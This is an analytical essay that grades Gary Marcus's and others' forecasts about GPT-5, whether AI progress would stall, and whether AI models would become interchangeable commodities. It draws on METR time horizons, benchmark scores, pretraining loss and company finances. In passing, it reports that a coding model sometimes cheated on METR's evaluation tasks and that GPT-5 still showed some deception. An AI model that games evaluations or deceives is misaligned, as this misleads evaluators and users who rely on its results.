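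The contract defined "best" narrowly, so this doesn't necessarily show that the bettors had watched the presentation and lost faith in the company. According to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, the winner would be the company with the top text score on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, at noon Eastern time on 31 August. The contract used the version without "style control", an adjustment that reduces the advantage of longer or more heavily formatted answers.

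Soon after the launch, GPT-5 had 1,462 points on that version and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1,471. On the scale that such rankings use, a model with a lead of *d* points should win this share of the votes:

Expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A nine-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 51.3%. The two models were nearly tied, so the contract's all-or-nothing payout depended on a tiny difference. Lambert noted that GPT-5 came first in every category on the leaderboard's standard ranking, which included the adjustment. The forecaster Peter Wildeford also doubted that the votes were much evidence of quality, arguing in *GPT-5* that the typical voter can no longer tell a good model from a great one.

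Bettors had thought OpenAI would probably have the top model, and it turned out to be slightly behind, so the drop does show that they had expected more, though not that they considered GPT-5 a bad model. The new price was also the better forecast. Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* records that Google won, so the squared error was 0.56 for the 75% forecast and 0.02 for the 14% one.

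### The claim of vindication

Marcus summed up GPT-5 as "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". A journalist wrote to him that people online were calling the launch "Gary Marcus Day", and some who disliked him posted, with regret, that he was right. He argued that the model failed because language models do not generalize well beyond their training data. Every attempt to build a GPT-5-level model had failed for the same reason, he said, which was "exactly what it means to hit a wall".

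About a week later, Marcus wrote in *OpenAI's Waterloo?* that the press now cast him as a hero instead of a villain. He was especially pleased with Newport's article in *The New Yorker*, which said that "the views of critics like Marcus seem increasingly moderate". On his own site, Newport described GPT-5 more mildly as "just fine", better than earlier models for some purposes and worse for others. He credited Marcus with predicting this outcome for years.

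Marcus also cited Michael Rovatsos, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, but Rovatsos had been much more careful. In *GPT-5*, published by the university, he suggested that the router "may well be an admission" that language models could not improve much further toward AGI. "If so," he continued, it would vindicate those who had long argued that AI had to move beyond language models. That conclusion depends on the router being such an admission, and a company might also add one just to save money. Altman gave a similar explanation, saying that OpenAI could have made another giant model but did not have enough chips to serve everyone who would want it.

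Karpf, another skeptical newsletter writer, drew a narrower conclusion in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism*. He thought the launch marked the end of the simple story that enough chips, power and data would soon produce machines that could solve all of physics, but he expected the AI bubble to grow.

Marcus was more accurate about the technology than about OpenAI's marketing. He conceded that the prediction he had got "most deeply wrong" was that OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something truly remarkable. This belief explains both of his misses. If no great leap was near, GPT-5 would probably not appear in 2025. Once a release was obviously coming, the same belief implied that the model would be astonishing.

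### Whether GPT-5 fell short

Even reviewers who liked GPT-5 agreed that it was not the leap people had hoped for. Wildeford called it an incremental step. He cited the mathematician Daniel Litt, who found no noticeable improvement in mathematical work, and the forecaster Jesse Richardson, who didn't think it was good at forecasting elections. Lambert called it a solid step but "nothing like a step change", and the technology analyst Benedict Evans used nearly the same words. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) notes that GPT-5 could also take in less text at once than the earlier GPT-4.1, which handled a million tokens.

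Of the three reviewers, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, defended GPT-5 most strongly. He argued in his review, *GPT-5*, that at least two of the new models were the best of their kind, and that many people had judged the fast model when they should have tried the reasoning one. But he accepted that the release was overhyped, and that the jump from GPT-4o and o3 to GPT-5 was much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

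How far GPT-5 seems to fall short depends on which model it is compared with. Before the launch, Marcus correctly predicted that it would be a lot better than GPT-4. After the launch, he compared it with Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, and found it barely better. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Gostev, who went back to a GPT-4 model from 2023 and struggled to find an interesting task that it could do. OpenAI had already released much of the improvement over GPT-4 in GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Wildeford thought that o1 should have been named GPT-5.

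These comparisons also support the second half of Marcus's January forecast. Gostev's examples mostly involved coding, for which companies can generate and check practice problems in bulk. Wildeford found that GPT-5's writing got worse when it thought for longer. He wondered how well the new training methods would carry over to writing, research and other work that is hard to check automatically, a distinction close to Marcus's.

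The disappointment was also strongest among people who followed AI closely. In *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a nontechnical writer recalls naively expecting another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Most ChatGPT users had no such expectation. Wildeford estimated that about 98% of users paid nothing, and for them GPT-5 was faster and better than what they'd had. Lambert guessed that 99% of users would be happy with it, and Mowshowitz reported that use of OpenAI's models rose after the launch.

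Wildeford thought GPT-5 "should only be disappointing if you had unrealistic expectations". This is true, but Altman had encouraged those expectations, and Marcus deserves credit for telling people for years to ignore such promises. Marcus wrote that people might have been fine with another incremental update if Altman had not kept hinting at so much more.

GPT-5 did fall short of expectations. Taken together, Marcus's forecasts about it were *partly right*. His January forecast about a "GPT-5 level" model was right. His July guarantee that GPT-5 would blow people's minds was wrong by his own account, since he described the reaction as "major disappointment". Some of that reaction came from the charts, the router and the loss of GPT-4o, none of which he had predicted. Newport and Rovatsos wrote after the launch, so their assessments don't count as forecasts.

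### The faults that remained

On launch day, Marcus wrote that GPT-5 did not appear to have solved any of the problems on his July list. Nobody could have checked this properly within a few hours, but most of the list proved correct.

| Marcus's forecast for GPT-5 | Evidence at the end of 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stupid errors that are hard to anticipate | Users posted examples within hours, and the router made quality harder to predict | right |
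| Unreliable reasoning, especially in long and complex situations | It still had trouble following the rules of chess | right |
| Common hallucinations; guardrails too weak or too strong | It hallucinated less than earlier models but had not stopped | right |
| Output that does not connect reliably to other programs | Programs could get data in a fixed format, but agents still misunderstood what users wanted | partly right |
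| Not AGI | OpenAI called it a step toward AGI | right |
| Alignment still unsolved | Wildeford reported less deception than with o3, but not none | right |
| Within a decade, a shift from pure scaling to combining many techniques | Not due until 2035 | – |

Much of the early evidence consists of examples that people chose to post, and people rarely post a correct answer to an ordinary question. Rovatsos showed a faulty map of North America. Marcus showed a picture that he thought anyone in a bike shop could have improved on, though some readers objected that GPT-5 still used an older model to make images. When Marcus tried GPT-5 himself for about an hour, it got several of his questions right and did badly only on images. Such examples show that the faults still existed, which is all that Marcus's forecasts required, but not how common the faults were.

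GPT-5's clearest improvement was that it made errors less often. Wildeford and Lambert both noted fewer hallucinations, and Wildeford considered this one of the main benefits for ordinary users. But the July list has no more thresholds than the original, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 get the same verdict on every prediction that has come due, even though GPT-5 was a much better model.

Republishing the list also gave Marcus more time on the seventh item. Its deadline of "within a decade" moved from the end of 2032, counting from December 2022, to mid-2035, counting from July 2025. His qualifier, "maybe much less", doesn't set an earlier deadline.

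How much credit Marcus deserves for the six items depends on who expected something else. Altman promised an expert in every subject, and Marcus recalled that Microsoft's chief technology officer had also said GPT-5 would be on a par with people with PhDs. A reader who believed these executives would have learned a lot from Marcus's list. But Wildeford, who expected fairly fast progress, had predicted only an improvement in line with earlier ones. The status-quo forecast, that GPT-5 would be somewhat better than o3 and have the same kinds of faults, would have done at least as well as Marcus's.

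## Predictions that progress would stall

Most people who took GPT-5 as proof that progress had stalled were comparing it with models released a few months earlier. Testing that claim requires measurements that cover several years. It also requires a close reading of each skeptic's forecast, because some forecasts were much stronger than others.

### What each writer claimed

In March 2022 Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus*. In the text he wrote, more cautiously, that the field might already be close to diminishing returns from scaling. By November 2024, after reports of trouble with OpenAI's Orion, he considered the diminishing returns confirmed.

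Diminishing returns are compatible with steady progress. Under the scaling laws OpenAI researchers published in 2020, ten times as much computing power lowers a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by only about 11%. So believers in scaling already expected each improvement to cost more than the last, and thought the improvements were worth the money. Marcus evidently meant that the improvements were becoming too small to justify the cost.

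His older, narrower claim is that scaling alone will not produce human-level AI, even if the models get better every year. Astral Codex Ten quotes him calling GPT-2 both a triumph and "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches". In 2022 he accepted that GPT-3 answered more questions correctly than GPT-2 had, but denied that larger collections of word sequences would ever give a model real understanding.

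Zitron went furthest. By Luu's account, he said repeatedly in 2024 and 2025 that language models could not improve further, for fundamental reasons. In one version of the argument, hallucination rates would not fall any further, which capped performance at its 2024 level. Zitron also said in December 2024 that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year before. Although these last two claims are not forecasts, together they imply that almost nothing changed between December 2023 and January 2026. Luu allows that Zitron may have been speaking loosely, and notes that he admitted in mid-2026 to limited improvement.

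In August 2025, Newport forecast that products would get better but that there would be no more large leaps. The forecast is in his argument rather than his headline, which was a question and so can't be judged as a prediction.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, publishes the best-known long-run measurement. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written like this:

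Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and found that it could do 26-minute tasks 80% of the time, which implies that b is about 0.83. On a task that takes a person eight hours, the same curve gives GPT-5 about a 26% chance of success.

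The two-hour figure measures how long tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 can work alone. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. GPT-5's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed knew no more about each project than a new hire would, so an experienced employee would often be quicker.

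METR's estimates have wide error margins. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The model sometimes cheated, and counting those attempts as successes would have raised the estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes.

Much of this uncertainty, though, comes from the choice of tasks, and it shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction. When METR removed seven faulty tasks, the horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both rose by about 28%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time, which is what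 matters for a forecast that progress will stall, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

### GPT-5 and the models after it

From 2019 to early 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. GPT-4's was about five minutes, so that trend implied roughly an hour and a half for GPT-5, which was released 29 months later. GPT-5's actual time horizon was well above that. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers the summer of GPT-5's release, says that AI may recently have advanced faster than the long-term trend.

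Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably strong arguments that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August. He calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024, and he saw no very large jumps. GPT-5 therefore disappointed people who expected explosive progress, but it was still ahead of the old trend.

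AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode about METR's method, gives the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the later figures.

| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | about 5.9 hours |
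| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, so the last three figures are not exactly comparable with the first three. It also corrected its figure for Opus 4.6, which it had first reported as 14.5 hours.

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, so success on them can overstate a model's usefulness. In a randomized trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI tools, though they believed the tools were speeding them up. METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. But a constant gap between tests and practice would not hide a stall, because test scores would have stopped rising if models had stopped improving.

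Other measurements also show progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that capabilities began to improve faster around the arrival of reasoning models. One of its four measures, based on a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed steady improvement but no acceleration. Luu has such a low opinion of METR's benchmark that he would rather trust his own impressions. He still concluded that Zitron was wrong, and pointed to how much AI video had improved between 2023 and 2025.

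### Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4, and GPT-4 with GPT-3

*New Scientist* reported in August 2025 that GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 were smaller on many benchmarks than GPT-4's gains over GPT-3. When Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, asked the reporter which benchmarks he meant, he received two examples, which he gives in *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, while GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 scored 67% and GPT-5 scored 93.4%.

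These numbers are correct, but they do not show a slowdown, because the room for gains shrinks as scores approach the maximum. GPT-4 gained 67 points on HumanEval, which left only 33, so even a perfect successor could have gained only half as much. Measured by failure rate, GPT-5 improved more than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 cut failures from 100% to 33%, a factor of three, and GPT-5 cut them from 33% to 6.6%, a factor of five.

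Harder tests can instead overstate progress. Researchers tend to adopt a benchmark because current models do badly on it, which leaves the next generation plenty of room to improve. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%. Epoch AI, which compared the two generations, deliberately picked tests that the earlier model in each pair had struggled with, and called its comparison difficult and subjective.

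Time horizons have no fixed maximum, which makes them better for comparing gains between models. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Lovely took similar figures as a sign of a relative slowdown, but the second gain also took less time. GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4. On average, the horizon doubled every 6.6 months in the first period and every 6.2 months in the second, so by this measure the pace was practically unchanged.

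A statistical problem weakens that conclusion. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Outside that range, longer tasks are harder in the way METR assumes. GPT-4's time horizon was five minutes, so much of the increase to GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes fell within the range where longer tasks are barely harder, and only the last factor of about 4.6 was above it. GPT-3's time horizon was nine seconds, so GPT-4 had to improve on it by a factor of 13 just to reach that range. If Fithian is right, GPT-4 was a bigger advance than GPT-5. All the gains after GPT-5 are above 30 minutes, where this objection does not apply.

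### Why GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling

After GPT-5 launched, Marcus presented it as the latest failure of scaling, but it was probably not a scaled-up model. OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more computing power to train each whole-number generation of GPT than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely broke that pattern and used less than GPT-4.5, which came out a little over five months earlier.

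The explanation is post-training, the further training that follows pretraining. Until late 2024, companies typically used about 100 times more computing power for pretraining than for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made extra post-training much more valuable. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million, respectively. Epoch AI describes the tenfold saving as a rough estimate.

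OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. That would have required more experiments, more time and more specialized training data than it had, while competitors were gaining on it. So it applied them to a smaller model. (The estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on computing for research probably rose in 2025.)

GPT-4.5 was a better test, and its result was more favorable to Marcus. OpenAI built a larger model, it impressed few people, and the company changed direction. Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 fit this account. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. Give a model the words "I really like", note the probability p that it assigns to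 the word that actually comes next, and repeat this over a long text:

Loss = −mean of ln(p)

Loss measures prediction error, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning.

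In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Such a failure doesn't prove that larger pretraining runs had stopped producing better models, because a company that can't get a bigger run to work learns less about scaling than one that completes the run and gets a mediocre model.

Newport was therefore right about where the improvements were coming from, but he seems to have underestimated how large they could be. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3. The two models had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results.

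### The lists of failures that later models fixed

Marcus often supported his claims about scaling with lists of questions that a model had got wrong. In early 2025, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, traced how several generations of models did on these lists. In January 2020, Marcus published questions that GPT-2 could not answer, and two years later GPT-3 could answer most of them. About a year after he published 15 problems that GPT-3 got wrong, GPT-4 could solve most of them.

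Marcus's next set of questions was out of date when he published it. In early 2025 he listed mistakes by the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. In Todd's test, the newer o1, which cost $20 a month, avoided those mistakes. It listed the states that GPT-4o had left out, added a column for population density, and counted the vowels in each state's name.

The check was informal. Todd ran out of patience and asked about vowels only for the states, although Marcus had also used Canadian provinces. He assumed that the tables still contained some errors. The method also favors later models. A list of only one model's failures includes some that were bad luck, so even an equally good model would probably do better on it. Companies may also have trained later models on questions that Marcus had made famous. That can't explain o1's answers, because OpenAI had released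 o1 before Marcus published the questions.

Marcus responded to this pattern in 2022. He granted that the chance of a correct answer to any given question had gone up, but said that he and his colleague Ernie could still easily find new questions that the model got wrong. This was still true of GPT-4.

Alexander thought that failures in GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not show that later models would fail too. If GPT-2 could answer 20% of all reasoning questions and GPT-3 could answer 40%, Marcus could find failures in both, but a later model might still reach 100%. Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Few people would conclude from her mistakes that she could never learn to reason.

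The lists were good evidence of current models' limits but repeatedly failed to predict the limits of the next ones. Marcus was right that every model would have failures, but anyone who treated a particular failure as permanent would usually have been wrong within two or three years.

### Verdicts on the strong and narrow claims

| Forecast | Verdict at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | wrong |
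| Zitron, 2024–2025: language models can't improve any further | wrong |
| Marcus, 2024: language models have reached diminishing returns | partly right |
| Newport, 2025: better products but no more large leaps | right |
| Marcus: scaling alone will not produce human-level AI | right |

The strong claim, that progress would stall, was wrong. By December 2025 the best time horizon was more than 50 times GPT-4's, and even a large measurement error would leave most of that gain. Whatever happened in 2024, deep learning was not hitting a wall in March 2022, even if Marcus meant only a limit to scaling and not to AI in general. GPT-4 came out a year after his essay, and it was the kind of large pretraining leap that critics later said GPT-5 had failed to repeat.

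The forecast about diminishing returns was more accurate. Pretraining contributed little to OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and the end of 2025. But Marcus applied the forecast to language models as a whole, and over the same period extra computing power for post-training gave excellent returns.

Newport's forecast counts as right only because the cutoff came less than five months after he wrote it. The best horizon roughly doubled in that time, far less than the 25-fold gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

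The narrow claim, that scale alone is not enough, is also *right* at the cutoff. No one had built human-level AI by then, with or without scaling, and the companies had made most of their recent progress by adding new methods. But the claim deserves only modest credit, because the cutoff favors claims of this kind and informed opponents were not confident of the opposite. Alexander, who was defending scaling against Marcus, gave a 40% chance that AGI would need no further fundamental change in approach, which implies he thought scaling the existing design would more likely than not fall short.

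Alexander and Marcus disagreed more sharply about what else AI would need. Alexander gave a 66% chance that AGI would arrive without a major shift toward the neurosymbolic systems that Marcus recommends. The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 were still language models, and their success doesn't show that Marcus had found the right alternative.

### Evidence from 2026

METR's Ajeya Cotra, who expected fast progress, also made predictions for 2026 that were too cautious. She made them on 14 January, and a month later she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the ones about software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

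By May the best models had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

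Pretraining also improved again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next piece of text had been rising by 2% a year and was now rising by 17%. Scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in computing power removes a fixed percentage of an ever smaller loss.

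This evidence is limited. The test used a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artifact of the measurement. The writer gw suggests more simply that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and then benefited from two years of accumulated research all at once. Broader capability indices also show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch, that models differ in how well they use the extra text they write while working on a problem. But even a return to the old rate would not be a stall, and METR's separate study of Anthropic also points to acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about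 twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

The most dramatic result came in mathematics, where an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. gw guesses that the model was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on the same pretraining. The result is hard to reconcile with Newport's forecast of no more large leaps. It fits better with Marcus's view in January 2025 that models would improve most where companies can generate good practice problems, though he had not expected anything on this scale.

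The narrow claim held up better in 2026 than the strong one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), pointed out that loss measures only what a model has gained from pretraining. Reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems, comes afterwards and does not affect loss. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and time to find better ways to train models. Both are ways to improve models without a bigger pretraining run.

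Better data mattered too. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Whether this counts for or against Marcus depends on the definition of scaling, because collecting more text is scaling but filtering it better is closer to a new method. The experiments were tiny by industry standards, so the proportions may differ for the largest models.

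Models remained much weaker at work that computers cannot check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections based on METR's chart with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected length was 33 times what OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times what Google observed, and he found that the gap was growing. If so, METR's chart increasingly overstates progress in ordinary work. OpenAI's observed task lengths were still rising, but much more slowly than projected.

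## Predictions that AI models would become interchangeable

AI models can keep improving without making much money for the companies that build them. If every company's models improve at about the same rate, customers can switch freely and sellers have to compete mainly on price, which economists call commoditization. Marcus has predicted something close to this since March 2024. For 2025, he expected that companies would still find it hard to gain a lasting technical advantage, that American and Chinese models would converge, and that some European ones would catch up.

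The claim is easier to check as four forecasts:

1. Many companies will build models of about the same quality.
2. Prices will fall.
3. No company will keep a technical lead.
4. Profits will be small and shared by many companies.

The first three of these predictions could all come true in an industry where one or two firms earn nearly all the money, though people often treat the whole set as one prediction.

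### How many companies reached the same level

Marcus forecast 7 to 10 GPT-4-level models in 2024, and Habryka counted more than 20. The 20 that Habryka named came from 11 companies, including ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Four were from OpenAI. Marcus expected profits to be split 7 to 10 ways, so he may have meant companies, in which case he was off by only one.

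However, Habryka judged by computing power, and a company can use a lot of it on a mediocre model. Willison's leaderboard, where 18 organizations had models ranked above the original GPT-4, is a better guide to quality. Marcus's forecast was well below that count, and it remains *partly right* for 2024.

By the end of 2025, GPT-4's level was too low to be a useful standard. A better test is how close companies were to the best model of the day. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, on which the original GPT-4 gets 126. These are its scores for models from eight companies:

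| Company | Model | Released in 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | December | 153.7 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November | 153.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 149.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July | 147.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | December | 146.5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B | July | 145.8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | November | 145.6 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.7 | December | 144.6 |

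The eight scores have converged a lot. They are all within about nine points of each other, while GPT-5 is 24 points above GPT-4. But the four American companies hold the top four places, and DeepSeek's December model scored slightly below o3, which OpenAI had released in April. European companies did not catch up either, so this forecast is *partly right* for 2025 too.

### Prices at constant quality

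The price of a company's newest model is a poor measure of whether AI is getting cheaper, because the newest model keeps getting better. The usual solution is to hold quality constant, for example by picking a benchmark score, finding the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and comparing the prices per token. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price of equivalent performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. A tenfold fall over that period is about 70% a year. The rate varied a lot between tasks.

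Some of the steepest price drops came from new competitors. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model. It rivaled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% that June.

The forecast of falling prices is therefore *right* for both years. But falling prices are weaker evidence of commoditization than they appear, because they can result from competitors undercutting each other, which squeezes margins, or from the product becoming cheaper to supply, which need not. Epoch AI thinks both happened. Measuring how much pressure sellers were under requires looking at their margins.

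### How long a technical lead lasted

The top model by Epoch AI's scores changed four times between April and December 2025, from OpenAI's o3 to xAI's Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 in August, Gemini 3 Pro in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Some of these leads were much smaller than the margins of error, which span about ten points. Grok 4 beat o3 by less than 0.2 points, and GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by about 0.3. It was therefore unclear which company had the best model at the end of the year.

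A lead also has to last, and one way to measure this is by how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take to match the best closed ones. This is a good test because many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so once it matches a closed model, customers can get that level of ability from any of those companies.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a closed model with an equal or higher score first became publicly available to when the open model's weights were released. By this method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was 71 days behind, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Those gaps date back to the releases of GPT-4o and the preview of o1, respectively.

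In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, the research firm SemiAnalysis found that open models took much longer to match the same two closed models (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). It ran benchmarks that were popular when each model came out. Llama 3.1 405B scored well below GPT-4o, and no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. R1 also scored below o1-preview, and an updated version matched it only eight and a half months after o1-preview's release. SemiAnalysis adds that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, which is surely an exaggeration.

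The choice of test accounts for much of this disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by roughly four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train a model on material that resembles public questions, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide to new work. The lag also varies by subject. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the lag in carrying out cyberattacks at six to ten months for most of 2025. In October of that year, Epoch AI found an average lag of about three months on its general index.

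At the end of 2025, a technical lead lasted between three and ten months. Cloutier and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which one company pulls ahead with an advance, then its rivals work out what it did and copy it. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training their own models on the leader's answers. Each of the last two cycles took about half as long as the one before.

Marcus was right about the technical moat in both years. OpenAI had a real lead in reasoning models at the end of 2024, and a strict scorer might take off half a point for it. But Marcus's forecast was about lasting leads, and this one was largely gone within a year.

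### Revenue, losses and who earned the money

Companies that compete on price should have trouble making a profit, and both leading AI startups lost a great deal. The best figures are for Anthropic, which prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, relays what Reuters found in a draft of its prospectus:

| Anthropic | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
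| Revenue | about $0.4 billion | nearly $4.6 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.98 billion | $8.06 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | about $8 | about $1.75 |

Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $7.33 billion in 2025, far more than its customers paid it. Its net loss was $42 billion, but about $34 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of financing that could convert into shares. OpenAI was reportedly on course to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of about $3.7 billion, and Marcus noted that the company did not expect a profit until at least 2029.

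Price competition may not have caused these losses, since a company with no competitors could also lose billions by spending several times its revenue on its next model. Still, Marcus predicted small profits, and the model companies made no profit.

The other half of the forecast, that many companies would share the profits, did worse. There were no profits to share, so the closest available measure is revenue, which was highly concentrated. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put her company's annualized revenue at more than $20 billion, about two-thirds of Epoch AI's end-of-2025 total for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Outsiders can't calculate exact market shares because Google doesn't report Gemini's revenue separately, but revenue was clearly not spread evenly over seven to ten companies.

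According to Dina, nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from two customers, and many of its largest customers had no long-term contract. This favors the skeptics, because customers that large have a strong reason to ask rivals for a better price.

| Forecast | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Many companies reach the same level | partly right | partly right |
| Prices fall | right | right |
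| No company keeps a technical lead | right | right |
| Profits are small and widely shared | partly right | partly right |

This combined forecast does not count as right, but item 3 of Marcus's 2025 list does, because there he predicted "modest or nonexistent" profits without mentioning sharing.

### Technical and commercial moats

An AI company can keep its customers for reasons that have little to do with how good its model is, as makers of brand-name painkillers do. Their pills often cost several times as much as generics with the same active ingredient, and plenty of people buy them. Anyone may copy a pill once its patent has expired, but the brand keeps a commercial advantage because customers know its name and shops put it at eye level.

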